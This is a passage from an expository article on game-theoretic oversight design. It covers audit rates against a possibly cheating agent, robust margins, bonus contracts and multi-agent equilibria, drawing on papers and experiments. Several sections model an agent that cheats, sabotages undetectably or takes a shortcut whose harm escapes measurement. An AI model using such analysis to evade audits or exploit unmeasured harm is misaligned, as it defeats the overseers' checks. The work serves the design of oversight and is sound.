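$$\frac{\delta}{m}\,\bigl(H-u_O(z,y^*)\bigr).$$

The general bound is more useful for showing that caution is cheap in a whole class of games than for setting an audit rate.

The gap also limits the damage from wrong estimates of the agent's payoffs. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) shows how to construct a design that falls short of the true optimistic payoff by at most order $\varepsilon/\Delta$, where $\varepsilon$ measures the error in the estimate. The overseer can calculate $\Delta$ from its estimate, provided the result exceeds $5\varepsilon$, because the true gap is at most $2\varepsilon$ smaller.

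$R(\delta)$ changes gradually as long as $\delta$ stays well below the gap. Raising $\delta$ to $\delta'$ lowers the scaled payoff by at most $(\delta'-\delta)/(\Delta-\delta)$. But this bound compares two designs, each made for its own value of $\delta$, so it does not apply when an overseer has underestimated the losses the agent will accept. With an audit rate of 11 percent, the overseer's payoff is −0.11 against an agent that accepts losses up to 0.09, and −9.56 against one that accepts losses up to 0.11 and cheats.

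### When the overseer cannot buy enough margin

If $\Delta$ is zero, guarding against even a tiny loss can greatly reduce the overseer's payoff. Gan and colleagues give the simplest case, in which the overseer has only one design and the agent has two actions that give it the same payoff but are worth 1 and 0 to the overseer. The optimistic payoff is 1, but $R(\delta)$ is 0 for every positive $\delta$.

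A zero gap is harmless if it comes from an action the overseer doesn't need, because the mixture only has to favour the action the optimistic design relies on.

If the gap is negative, some action is never a best response, but the overseer can't ignore it if the agent accepts small losses. Suppose the agent in the audit game can also sabotage the overseer's systems in a way that audits can't detect, and that doing so lowers its payoff by 0.05. It would never do this if it always took its best option. But an overseer that allows for an agent accepting losses of up to 0.1 has to guard against sabotage at every audit rate that would make the agent comply, because the agent loses only 0.05 whatever the rate. More audits don't change this loss, so the overseer has to find another way to increase it.

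Even when the gap is positive, the overseer's payoff can fall suddenly once $\delta$ exceeds the gap. Gan and colleagues illustrate this with five designs and five actions, where both parties get nothing unless the agent takes the action that matches the design. The five matches are worth 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to the overseer. If they are worth 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 1 to the agent, the gap is 0.01.

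| $\delta$ | Overseer's robust payoff |
|---|---|
| up to 0.01 | 1 |
| above 0.01, up to 0.02 | 0.8 |
| above 0.02, up to 0.03 | 0.6 |
| above 0.03, up to 0.04 | 0.4 |
| above 0.04, up to 1 | 0.2 |

The agent gains only 0.01 by cooperating with the overseer's favourite outcome, and no mixture of designs can increase that gain. Each time $\delta$ passes another step, the overseer has to settle for an outcome that the agent has a stronger incentive to choose, and the overseer's robust payoff drops. Such drops can occur when $\delta$ exceeds the gap, but they don't have to. In the audit game the gap is 1, yet the robust payoff declines smoothly until $\delta$ reaches 9. Beyond that, even constant audits can't rule out cheating, and the payoff falls from −1 to −6.

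### Two simpler designs that fall short

Since a robust design is hard to compute in large games, an overseer may be tempted to use one that is easier to find. It could keep the optimistic design and hope for the best, or it could use the maximin design, which is the best one if the agent might take any action at all, regardless of its own payoffs. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which both are poor substitutes:

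| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 1, ½ | ¼, ½ | 0, 0 |
| Design B | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| Design C | ¼, ½ | ¼, ½ | ¼, ½ |

The optimistic overseer chooses A and expects 1, but gets ¼ if the agent takes action 2. The maximin overseer chooses C and gets ¼, because A and B would give it nothing if the agent took action 3. The robust overseer gets ½ from design B for any $\delta$ up to ½, because it can disregard action 3, which would lower the agent's payoff by ½. Compared with this, the other two approaches each lose a quarter of the full range of payoffs.

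Actions 1 and 2 always give the agent the same payoff in this game, so design A fails even against an agent that never accepts a loss. The audit game shows the same pattern with a positive gap. Against an agent that accepts losses of less than 0.1, the optimistic audit rate of 10 percent guarantees the overseer only −9.6, while the robust rate of 11 percent gives −0.11. Under the maximin design, the overseer audits every task and gets −1 because the agent complies. This is lower than the robust payoff because the maximin design also protects against an agent that would give up 9 in order to cheat.

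### Small losses on every task, or on average

Limiting the agent's loss to $\delta$ on each choice is stricter than limiting it to $\delta$ on average. Lin and Chen (2024) point out in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* that an agent that loses only $\delta$ on average may lose $\sqrt\delta$ on some actions, provided it takes them with probability at most $\sqrt\delta$. In the worst case, the overseer's loss is then of order $\sqrt\delta$, much larger than $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small.

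Suppose that the overseer in the audit game sets a margin of $m$, and that the agent is willing to lose $\delta$ on average. Each act of cheating costs the agent $m$, so it can cheat on a share $\delta/m$ of the tasks. Compared with the optimistic payoff of −0.1, the overseer loses

$$\frac{m}{10}+\frac{\delta}{m}\,(9.5-0.5m).$$

A wider margin costs more in audits but makes cheating rarer. The best compromise is $m=\sqrt{95\,\delta}$.

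| $\delta$ | Audit rate and loss if no single choice costs the agent $\delta$ or more | Audit rate and loss if the agent loses $\delta$ on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.1%, 0.001 | 19.7%, 0.19 |
| 0.0001 | 10.001%, 0.00001 | 11.0%, 0.019 |

An agent that makes random mistakes belongs in the right-hand column. Such mistakes are commonly modelled as quantal response, where the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$. Here $u$ is the agent's payoff from the action, and a higher $\lambda$ means greater precision. Lin and Chen show that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, this agent's average loss is at most $(1+\log(|A|\lambda))/\lambda$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With $\lambda=10$ in the audit game, the agent cheats 47.5 percent of the time at an audit rate of 10.1 percent, but only about 0.1 percent of the time at 17 percent. The overseer's payoff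 at 17 percent is about −0.18, which is better than the worst-case calculation suggests because quantal response makes mistakes rare when they would greatly reduce the agent's payoff. But the overseer has to know $\lambda$, while the robust approach doesn't require a model of the agent's mistakes.

A learning agent may also satisfy only the average limit. Lin and Chen study agents that don't know the design and adjust their behaviour from experience. Standard learning algorithms keep the agent's total loss over $T$ rounds, measured against the best fixed rule in hindsight, to the order of $\sqrt T$, so its average loss is of order $1/\sqrt T$. An overseer that keeps its design fixed may then lose up to the order of $T^{-1/4}$ per round on average. After 10,000 rounds, this loss is still about a tenth of the range of payoffs, up to a constant. Lin and Chen give an example in which the overseer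 can't avoid a loss of this order.

### Experiments with human attackers

Experiments in which people play against such designs provide some evidence on whether a margin is worthwhile. In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) turned airport security into a game about pirates. Three pirates guarded eight doors, one for each terminal at Los Angeles airport, and the subject chose one door to rob. The subject gained points if no pirate was behind the door and lost points otherwise, and each point was worth 15 cents. In total, 218 subjects played 2,960 games. The main comparison involved 178 engineering students, with 40 playing in each setting.

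The experiment used four sets of payoffs. In three, an unfavourable choice at a tie substantially lowered the pirates' payoff, with worst cases of −4.56, −4.21 and −3.16. The fourth was zero-sum. Before choosing, a subject saw either no information about the pirates' behaviour, 5 rounds of it, 20 rounds of it, or the exact probability of a guard at each door.

Pita and colleagues compared the optimistic design with robust designs that guarded against losses of up to 2.5 points. One version used only this margin. Another also allowed for anchoring, a tendency to assume that all possibilities are equally likely, by modelling people's view of the pirates' strategy as a mixture of the true probabilities and equal ones. They also included a maximin design and one that guarded all doors equally.

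The first set of payoffs shows what went wrong with the optimistic design. It left six of the eight doors worth about 1.4 points to the subject and the other two worth 1 point. It assumed that the subject would choose the single door that was best for the pirates. These are the results when subjects knew the exact probabilities:

| Design | Payoff promised to the pirates | Doors that give at least this payoff | Subjects who chose one of them |
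|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.39 | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| Margin only | −0.36 | 3 of 8 | 70% |
| Margin and anchoring | −0.30 | 5 of 8 | 95% |
| Maximin | −1.63 | 8 of 8 | 100% |

One time in eight, subjects chose the door that the optimistic design relied on, the same rate as random choice. The robust designs had more acceptable doors, so they would have done better even if subjects had chosen at random, but subjects chose those doors much more often than chance.

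The optimistic design had a predicted average payoff of 0.39 for the pirates, but the actual average was −2.19. This was worse than the average of about −1.5 they would have received if subjects had chosen at random. At least nine of the 40 subjects must have chosen one of the two doors where the pirates lost more than 4 points on average. The pirates never guarded one of these doors and guarded the other only 27 percent of the time, so subjects may have preferred a low risk of being caught. The design with a margin and anchoring had a predicted average of −0.30 and an actual average of −0.33.

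When Pita and colleagues pooled the first two sets of payoffs, this design did significantly better than every other design in all conditions where subjects had some information about the guards. It allowed for anchoring even when subjects could read the exact probabilities on the screen, so its success isn't due to the margin alone. The margin-only design also did better than the optimistic one when subjects had seen 20 rounds or knew the probabilities.

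The third set of payoffs reversed the result. When subjects knew the probabilities, the optimistic design did significantly better than all the others in the original comparison. It averaged about −1.5, far below its predicted −0.21, but the margin-only design's predicted payoff was only −1.66. The margin had lowered the predicted payoff by 1.45 points, about twice as much as with the first set, while the ties it guarded against were less dangerous. Pita and colleagues later tested a different allowance for anchoring on 40 new subjects and got −1.35, but they had already seen the first results. In the zero-sum game, the optimistic, margin-only and maximin designs were identical, as expected in theory.

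Pita and colleagues chose the margin of 2.5 points partly because it produced designs clearly different from both the optimistic and the maximin ones. They didn't derive it from how people behave, and a smaller margin might have done better with the third set of payoffs. The subjects earned money only from the treasure, so they had no reason to hurt the pirates. The experiments therefore show how much ordinary human imprecision can hurt an optimistic design, but they don't test an agent that gives up some of its own payoff to do damage.

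## Paying the agent for results

An overseer that can pay an agent can pay more when the work turns out well, rather than relying on guards or audits. This is useful when the overseer sees the results but not how the agent produced them, a situation economists call the hidden-action problem. A contract here is a rule that sets a payment for each possible outcome. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example with an AI agent. Companies usually pay for such systems by subscription or by the token (a small unit of text), but a brand could pay for a marketing agent according to profit or audience engagement.

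Suppose that action $a$ costs the agent $c_a$, and let $E_a$ denote the average over the outcomes that action may lead to. If the overseer values the outcomes at $r$ and the contract pays $t$ for them, the payoffs are

$$u_A(t,a)=E_a[t]-c_a,\qquad u_O(t,a)=E_a[r]-E_a[t].$$

Payments can't be negative, a condition known as limited liability. The overseer finds the cheapest contract for an action $a$ by solving

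$$\min_{t\ge 0}\ E_a[t]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_a[t]-c_a\ \ge\ E_b[t]-c_b\ \text{ for every other action } b.$$

It does this for each action, then picks the one that leaves it the most after payment. The constraint requires only "at least as good", so it permits ties.

### The cheapest contract ends in a tie

Suppose an agent can work carefully or carelessly. Careful work costs it 0.2 and succeeds with probability 0.9. Careless work costs it nothing and succeeds with probability 0.4. Success is worth 1 to the overseer and failure is worth 0. If the overseer pays a bonus $b$ for success, careful work gives the agent an expected payoff of $0.9b-0.2$ and careless work gives it $0.4b$. These are equal at $b=0.4$.

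| Bonus | Agent's payoff, careful | Agent's payoff, careless | Agent's best response | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | careless | 0.4 |
| 0.39 | 0.151 | 0.156 | careless | 0.244 |
| 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.16 | either | 0.54 or 0.24 |
| 0.42 | 0.178 | 0.168 | careful | 0.522 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | careful | 0.45 |

An optimistic overseer offers a bonus of 0.4 and expects a payoff of 0.54. If the agent is careless, the overseer gets 0.24, which is less than the 0.4 it would get with no bonus. To make the agent prefer careful work by a margin of $\delta$, the overseer must raise the bonus to $0.4+2\delta$. It pays a careful agent the bonus nine times in ten, so the margin costs it $1.8\delta$ on average. A margin of 0.01 requires a bonus of 0.42 and costs 0.018.

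The tie also arises outside this example. Suppose a contract made the agent strictly prefer a costly action to all others, including a free one. The overseer could then cut every payment by the same small percentage without changing the agent's choice, and would pay less on average, so the original contract was not the cheapest one. This argument assumes that payments cost the overseer something. If the "payment" is only a number in a training signal, the developer saves nothing by keeping it low and has no reason to stop at the tie.

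Limited liability, which rules out fining the agent, also matters. If the overseer could pay 0.3 for success and fine the agent 0.7 for failure, careful work would give the agent 0 and careless work −0.3, so the agent would prefer careful work. The overseer would get 0.7 whether the agent succeeded or failed, in effect selling the results to the agent for a fixed price of 0.7. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll 2015) says this solution would apply if payments could be negative. The only tie left would be between accepting the contract and refusing it, and a slightly lower price would break it.

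With more outcomes, the cheapest contract can look odd, but it still leaves the agent with a tie between two levels of effort. In the main example in the survey by Dütting and colleagues, outcomes are worth 0, 1 or 7. Moderate effort costs the agent 1 and produces 1 or 7 with equal probability. High effort costs 2 and produces 7 five times in six and 1 otherwise. The best contract pays 3 for the outcome worth 7 and nothing for the others. The agent then gets 0.5 on average from either level of effort, while the overseer gets 2.5 from moderate effort and 3.5 from high effort. Paying 3.03 instead of 3 makes the agent prefer high effort by 0.01 and costs the overseer 0.025.

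Dütting and colleagues assume the favourable choice and defend it with the argument from small adjustments. But not every small adjustment works. If the overseer in the first example pays 0.4 for success and adds 0.01 for failure, the agent strictly prefers careless work, because careless work fails more often. For linear contracts, which pay a fixed share of the outcome's value, the survey describes raising the share as the safe adjustment. Overshooting the best share by $\varepsilon$ costs the overseer only about $\varepsilon$, while undershooting can make the overseer's payoff drop suddenly.

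### Moving payments towards the overseer's rewards

A safe direction exists for other contracts as well, and it leads to a general bound on the cost of caution. Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, extend robust Stackelberg equilibrium to contracts, so the overseer again guards against every action that costs the agent less than $\delta$. With rewards and costs between 0 and 1, and with $H$ again the optimistic payoff and $R(\delta)$ the robust one, they prove that

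$$R(\delta)\ \ge\ H-2\sqrt{\delta}+\delta.$$

The loss is therefore at most $2\sqrt\delta-\delta$, which goes to zero with $\delta$. Unlike the $\delta/\Delta$ bound for games without payments, this one doesn't depend on the inducibility gap.

To derive it, start with the best optimistic contract $t$ and the action $a^*$ that gives the overseer $H$. Then move every payment a fraction $\sqrt\delta$ of the way towards what the outcome is worth to the overseer:

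$$t'=(1-\sqrt\delta)\,t+\sqrt\delta\,r.$$

The average payment for an action rises by $\sqrt\delta\,E_a[r-t]$, which is $\sqrt\delta$ times the overseer's payoff from that action under the old contract. The agent's payoff is therefore now

$$u_A(t',a)=u_A(t,a)+\sqrt\delta\;u_O(t,a).$$

The shift gives the agent a small stake in the overseer's payoff, so actions that are better for the overseer become more attractive to the agent.

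Let $a$ be any action the agent might take under $t'$. It costs the agent less than $\delta$ compared with $a^*$, so

$$u_A(t,a)+\sqrt\delta\,u_O(t,a)\ >\ u_A(t,a^*)+\sqrt\delta\,H-\delta.$$

Under the old contract $a^*$ was a best response, so $u_A(t,a)$ is no larger than $u_A(t,a^*)$. Removing these two terms and dividing by $\sqrt\delta$ gives $u_O(t,a)>H-\sqrt\delta$. Any action that would have cost the overseer $\sqrt\delta$ or more under the old contract is therefore ruled out. The overseer has also given away a fraction $\sqrt\delta$ of its payoff, so it now gets

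$$u_O(t',a)=(1-\sqrt\delta)\,u_O(t,a)\ >\ (1-\sqrt\delta)(H-\sqrt\delta)\ \ge\ H-2\sqrt\delta+\delta,$$

where the last step holds because $H$ is at most 1.

The method comes from *The Complexity of Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2020), which applies it to an agent that deviates in the overseer's favour. The paper considers contracts that work only if the agent gives up as much as $\delta$ to do what the overseer wants, and cites evidence that workers sometimes make such gifts of effort to their employers. In the bonus example, an agent willing to give up 0.01 would work carefully for a bonus of 0.38, and the overseer would get 0.558. Relying on that generosity gains the overseer 0.018, the same amount it loses by guarding against an agent that deviates by 0.01 in the other direction. The paper shows that the same shift turns any contract that needs such a gift into one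 that doesn't, with the same limit on the loss.

### Why the inducibility gap drops out

In the game with only one design, guarding against any positive $\delta$ reduced the overseer's payoff from 1 to 0. Bacchiocchi and colleagues analyse a similar case in which the overseer can pay the agent. The agent has two free actions, one that always succeeds and one that always fails. Without payment, the agent is indifferent between them, but a payment of $\delta$ for success makes it prefer success by $\delta$ and leaves the overseer with $1-\delta$.

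Payments also remove, except in one case, the problem of a valuable action that the agent will take at a tie but never strictly prefers. The survey presents a theorem by Hermalin and Katz that some contract can make an action a best response unless a random mixture of other actions produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities at a lower cost to the agent. The problem remains if such a mixture has exactly the same cost, because the action can then be tied for best but never strictly best.

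Suppose the agent in the bonus example could also take moderate care, which costs 0.1 and succeeds with probability 0.65. Both numbers are halfway between those for careful and careless work, so moderate care is a best response only when all three are tied. The overseer's payoff from moderate care is also halfway between its payoffs from the other two, so at least one of them is always as good for the overseer. The overseer therefore loses nothing by being unable to make the agent strictly prefer moderate care. In the patrol with three targets on one route, the attacker's payoff from the middle target was also an average of two others, but the defender's was not. This difference can't arise if both parties' payoffs depend on the action only through its cost and the outcomes the contract pays for.

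Large margins are still expensive. If the agent can choose to do nothing at no cost to itself, the overseer has to leave it a payoff of at least $\delta$ to be sure that it works. Bacchiocchi and colleagues conclude that $R(\delta)$ is at most $W-\delta$, or zero if that is negative, where $W$ is the largest total payoff the two parties could share. With payments alone, the overseer has to hand over the whole margin. In the audit game, the margin came from the threat of a loss that a compliant agent never suffered, so a margin of half the payoff range reduced the overseer's payoff by only a twentieth of that range. With payments, however, the overseer's guaranteed payoff falls continuously as $\delta$ grows, without the sudden drops that can occur in other games once $\delta$ exceeds the inducibility gap.

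### The bound and the bonus

The bound is far too cautious for the two-action example. These are the overseer's losses compared with 0.54:

| $\delta$ | Loss with the smallest sufficient bonus | Loss after moving payments by $\sqrt\delta$ | General bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00018 (bonus 0.4002) | 0.0054 (bonus 0.406) | 0.0199 |
| 0.01 | 0.018 (bonus 0.42) | 0.054 (bonus 0.46) | 0.19 |
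| 0.05 | 0.09 (bonus 0.50) | 0.121 (bonus 0.534) | 0.397 |

For $\delta=0.01$ the bound guarantees the overseer only 0.35, less than the 0.4 it could get by paying no bonus. A shift of $\sqrt\delta$ is larger than necessary because, at the tie, careful work is worth 0.3 more to the overseer than careless work. A shift of 1/30 is therefore enough to make the agent prefer careful work by 0.01. This shift raises the bonus from 0.4 to 0.42, the same figure as before.

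The overseer should also check whether the margin is worth paying for. Once $\delta$ exceeds about 0.078, the bonus needed for careful work leaves the overseer with less than the 0.4 it would get by paying nothing and accepting careless work.

The square root matters when the agent has many options between careful and careless. If it can also take moderate care, a bonus of 0.42 is no longer enough for $\delta=0.01$, because the agent would lose only 0.005 by taking moderate instead of full care. The overseer has to pay 0.44, and its loss doubles to 0.036. If the agent can choose any level of care in between, with its cost and its chance of success rising in proportion, an agent that accepts losses just under 0.01 can be almost completely careless at a bonus of 0.42. The best bonus is then about 0.48, which guarantees the overseer about 0.403, a loss of 0.137.

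The derivation predicts this figure. With a shift of $s$ instead of $\sqrt\delta$, it limits the loss to $sH+\delta/s-\delta$. The best choice, $s=\sqrt{\delta/H}$, gives

$$2\sqrt{\delta H}-\delta,$$

which is 0.137 for $H=0.54$ and $\delta=0.01$. The first term is the cost of the agent's stake, and the second is the damage from actions too similar to the intended one for that stake to rule out. Bacchiocchi and colleagues show that their bound can't be improved in general, using a family of problems in which the loss gets closer to $2\sqrt\delta-\delta$ as the number of actions grows. An overseer that models only "careful" and "careless" may therefore underestimate how large a bonus it needs, since real work usually allows many degrees of care.

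### When payments cannot depend on the harm

The derivation requires a contract that pays the agent a share of everything the overseer cares about. Suppose the agent in the bonus example has a third option, a shortcut that, like careful work, costs 0.2 and succeeds with probability 0.9. The shortcut also does 0.5 of damage to the overseer, which the measured result doesn't include. Careful work and the shortcut give the agent the same payoff under every contract, so a larger bonus can't make it prefer careful work. With a bonus of 0.42, the overseer gets 0.522 if the agent works carefully and 0.022 if it takes the shortcut.

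The optimistic value is still 0.54. A cautious overseer does best to pay nothing. The agent then strictly prefers careless work, and the overseer gets 0.4. The loss of 0.14 doesn't shrink with $\delta$. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the overseer's reward depends only on outcomes that the contract can pay for.

If the shortcut costs the agent 0.19 instead of 0.2, the tie disappears, but the overseer is worse off. By Hermalin and Katz's theorem, no contract can make careful work a best response, even under the optimistic assumption, because the shortcut produces the same measured outcomes at a lower cost. A higher bonus for measured success would only encourage the agent to take the shortcut instead of being careless.

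The overseer needs a new measurement, but it doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose a check exposes the shortcut one time in ten and cancels the bonus when it does. If the shortcut has its original cost of 0.2 and the bonus is 0.42, the agent prefers careful work to the shortcut by about 0.038. The overseer gets 0.522 again, less the cost of the check.

A cap on payments can also prevent the shift. If the overseer can't pay more than 0.4 for success, it can create the tie but can't break it. It can again expect 0.54 only if the agent breaks the tie in the overseer's favour, and its best guaranteed payoff is 0.4. A cap of 0.41 allows a margin of 0.005, which is too small if the agent accepts losses of up to 0.01. Some caps don't prevent the shift. When Bacchiocchi and colleagues limit payments to the range from 0 to 1, the shifted payments stay in that range because they lie between the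 old payments and the overseer's rewards.

### When the overseer does not know every action

All these calculations assume that the overseer knows every action the agent can take. In Carroll's model, the overseer knows only some of them, and the agent may have any number of others. The overseer judges a contract by the lowest payoff it could yield, whatever those other actions are.

A linear contract still guarantees something. Suppose it gives the agent a share $\alpha$ of the result, and the best known action would give the agent $U(\alpha)$ after costs. Whatever the agent does instead must pay it at least that much. The overseer keeps $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ for every unit it pays, so its payoff is at least

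$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,U(\alpha).$$

Carroll proves that no other single contract can guarantee more than the best linear one. If the best guarantee comes from a known action with average result $m$ and cost $c$, the best share is $\sqrt{c/m}$ and the guarantee is $(\sqrt m-\sqrt c)^2$.

Suppose the overseer knows only that the agent can work carefully or do nothing. If these were the only options, a bonus of about 0.222 would be enough to induce careful work and would leave the overseer with 0.7. If the agent may also have actions the overseer doesn't know about, the best share to offer is 47 percent, which guarantees the overseer only 0.251. The worst case is an unknown action that takes no effort and succeeds about 47.6 percent of the time. With a 47 percent share, this action is exactly as good for the agent as careful work.

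Although the worst case involves a tie, breaking it in the overseer's favour doesn't improve the overseer's guarantee. A tied agent that favours the overseer works carefully. But the overseer also allows for unknown actions that succeed slightly more often than the tied one, and the agent would strictly prefer those. The overseer's payoff can therefore still come arbitrarily close to 0.251.

Carroll assumes that the agent breaks ties in the overseer's favour, and admits that this may seem at odds with worst-case reasoning. He treats the assumption as shorthand for a contract that comes with a recommended action, and says that other tie-breaking rules would give essentially the same results, except that a best contract might not exist. Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, prove that when the overseer draws its contract at random, the optimistic and pessimistic values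 are equal in the general case.

Drawing the agent's share at random helps because the agent sees the resulting contract, but its available actions can't depend on the draw. No single unknown action is therefore the worst for every share. When the overseer knows of only two actions, careful work and doing nothing, the best random contract draws a share between 0 and about 59 percent. This raises the guarantee from 0.251 to 0.371 under either tie-breaking rule.

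The exception arises when the best contract pays nothing. Suppose the overseer also knows that the agent can work carelessly, which takes no effort and succeeds 40 percent of the time. By Carroll's formula, careless work with no bonus guarantees 0.4, which is more than the overseer can guarantee by paying for careful work. But an unpaid agent is indifferent among all actions that take no effort, including any that never succeed. Paying no bonus therefore guarantees 0.4 if the agent breaks ties in the overseer's favour and 0 if it doesn't.

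A tiny bonus solves this problem. Under a bonus of 0.01, careless work earns the agent 0.004 on average, so the agent will only switch to another free action if that action succeeds at least 40 percent of the time. The overseer is therefore guaranteed at least 0.396. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which merges Peng and Tang's work with an independent study, adopts the unfavourable rule as its standard assumption. It confirms that this rule changes the guarantee of only one linear contract, the one that pays the agent nothing. It also confirms that as the agent's share shrinks towards zero, the guarantee approaches the value that the zero-pay contract has under the favourable rule.

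These results cover exact ties, but an agent that accepts small losses can do more damage. If it may lose up to $\delta$, then by the same reasoning its payment is at least $U(\alpha)-\delta$, so the overseer's guarantee falls by $\delta(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. With $\delta=0.01$ and a share of 47 percent, the guarantee falls by only about 0.011. With a share of 1 percent, the agent earns only 0.004 from careless work, so it could give that up and leave the overseer with a guarantee of zero. To guard against losses of 0.01 when careless work is known, the overseer should offer a share of about 16 percent, which guarantees 0.284 instead of 0.4.

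Carroll's guarantee also assumes that the agent gains nothing from an action except the payment. He notes that the model can allow for limited private benefits but doesn't suit cases where they could be very large. Suppose the overseer knows of only two actions, careful work and doing nothing, and an unknown action might give the agent a private benefit of up to 0.3. The best single contract then gives the agent a share of about 75 percent and guarantees the overseer only 0.058. If the private benefit could reach 0.7, the entire surplus from careful work, no contract would guarantee the overseer anything, however the agent breaks ties.

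## Several agents and more than one equilibrium

An overseer that pays one agent can usually break a tie by paying slightly more. With several agents this may not be enough, because the best action for each can depend on what the others do. The agents are then playing a game among themselves, which may have several equilibria. The design doesn't determine which one they reach, just as it doesn't determine what a single agent does at a tie. An optimistic overseer assumes the agents reach its best equilibrium, and a pessimistic overseer assumes they reach its worst.

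Multiple equilibria are harder to remove than ties. Each equilibrium may be strict, meaning that any agent who deviated alone would be worse off, and strict equilibria survive small changes in the design.

### Two agents on one project

Suppose agents A and B work on the same project. Working costs an agent 1 and shirking costs nothing. The project succeeds with probability 0.25 if neither works, 0.5 if one works and 1 if both do. The overseer sees only whether the project succeeded, and pays each agent a bonus $b$ if it did. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) uses an example of this form.

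If the other agent works, working yields $b-1$ and shirking yields $b/2$, so a bonus of 2 is enough. If the other agent shirks, working yields $b/2-1$ and shirking yields $b/4$, so the agent needs a bonus of 4.

| Bonus for each agent | Gain from working if the other works | Gain from working if the other shirks | Equilibria in definite actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | both work, both shirk |
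| 2.1 | 0.05 | −0.475 | both work, both shirk |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.25 | both work, both shirk |
| 4.1 | 1.05 | 0.025 | both work |

Raising the bonus from 2 to 2.1 removes the tie at joint work but hardly affects joint shirking, because an agent who alone switched to working would still lose 0.475.

In economics, a design achieves partial implementation if it has a good equilibrium, and unique implementation if that equilibrium is the only one. Partial implementation costs 4 in total here. Unique implementation costs slightly more than 8 if both agents must get the same bonus, but less if the overseer can offer them different bonuses. If it offers A just over 4, A works whatever B does. B knows this, so just over 2 is enough for B. For example, bonuses of 4.04 and 2.02 make each agent prefer working by 0.01. The total is then just over 6, and smaller margins would not bring it near 4.

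Suppose success is worth 10 to the overseer. With the equal bonuses of 2, its payoff is 6 if both agents work but only 1.5 if both shirk, which is less than the 2.5 it would get by paying nothing. The unequal bonuses guarantee it almost 4. If success is worth between about 5.3 and 8, the optimistic overseer pays both agents to work, while the cautious one does better to offer no bonus.

The unequal bonuses require only that A avoids an action that is worse for it whatever B does and that B expects this, not that the agents are in equilibrium. Halac and colleagues point out that, in team problems of this kind, joint work is the only equilibrium exactly when it is the only outcome that such reasoning allows.

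But the small additions leave little room for error. If B thinks A will work with probability $\mu$, B needs a bonus of at least

$$b(\mu)=\frac{4}{1+\mu}.$$

With a bonus of 2.02, B works only if it is at least 98 percent sure that A will work. An overseer that expects A to make occasional mistakes therefore needs a larger margin in B's bonus as well as in A's.

### Unequal pay for identical agents

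*Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter 2003, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2004) proves that unequal pay can be optimal even when the agents are identical and all of them are supposed to work. The cheapest design that guarantees that they all work gives every agent a different bonus if and only if returns are increasing, meaning that each additional worker raises the chance of success by more than the one before.

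The overseer ranks the agents and pays the first enough to work even if nobody else does, the second enough to work if the first does, and so on. Winter (2024), a set of lecture slides also titled *Incentives and Discrimination*, gives an example in which three agents have costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, and each one that shirks halves the chance of success. The lowest bonuses that guarantee all three work are 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004, so a negligible difference in cost determines which agent gets four times as much as another.

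The extra bonuses needed to rule out unfavourable equilibria grow quickly with the size of the team. With three agents whose costs are all 1, the ranked bonuses add up to 14, compared with 6 for partial implementation. With ten such agents, the totals are 2,046 and 20, because the first agent's bonus must make working worthwhile even if the other nine neglect the project.

These designs pay agents for the project's success, but the problem remains even when the overseer can see each agent's action and pay for it directly. *Contracting for Coordination* (Halac 2024) gives an example in which acting costs an agent 1 if the other also acts and 2 if it acts alone. Paying each agent 1 for acting makes joint action an equilibrium, but to guarantee it, the overseer must pay one agent 2 and the other 1.

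Halac's example illustrates a more general analysis by Segal (2003). In *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, Segal studied a principal whose trade with each agent affects the others, and asked what happens if the principal can't steer the agents to its preferred equilibrium or can't offer them different contracts. Either restriction reduces total trade if agents are more eager to trade when others trade more, but has little or no effect if they are less eager.

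The project example shows why if its probabilities of success become 0.25, 0.75 and 1, so that the second worker adds less than the first. An agent now needs a bonus of 4 if the other works but only 2 if the other shirks. Any bonus above 4 makes working the better choice in both cases, so an overseer that already pays for joint work can guarantee it by paying slightly more. Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, proves this for every project in which the agents' efforts substitute for each other in this way.

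The overseer may also be able to change how the agents' efforts combine. Hatakeyama describes two consultants who must produce an analysis and a report. If each takes one task, the project fails unless both work. No success bonus can rule out joint shirking, because a consultant who works alone never earns it. If each instead does half of both tasks, the project has a 50 percent chance of success when only one works. If working costs each consultant the equivalent of 1, a bonus just over 2 makes working best whatever the other does. Hatakeyama proves that when the firm can choose how efforts combine, the cheapest design that guarantees everyone works has each agent add the same amount to the chance of success and pays them all equally.

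An overseer that finds the worst-equilibrium assumption too pessimistic could instead assume that the agents settle on whichever equilibrium an agent would lose more by leaving. This doesn't lower the total payment in Halac's example. With equal payments of $w$, an agent loses $w-1$ by being the only one to leave joint action and $2-w$ by being the only one to leave joint inaction, so $w$ must exceed 1.5 and the total is again 3. In *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, Chan finds, for a large class of contracts, a ranked scheme that is optimal under every assumption more pessimistic than "potential maximization", a selection rule equivalent to this one in Halac's example.

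### Keeping the ranking secret

The ranked bonuses of 4 and 2 are public, so B knows that A will work, but A has no assurance that B will. Halac and colleagues show that the overseer can save money by offering bonuses privately and giving each agent partial assurance that the other will work.

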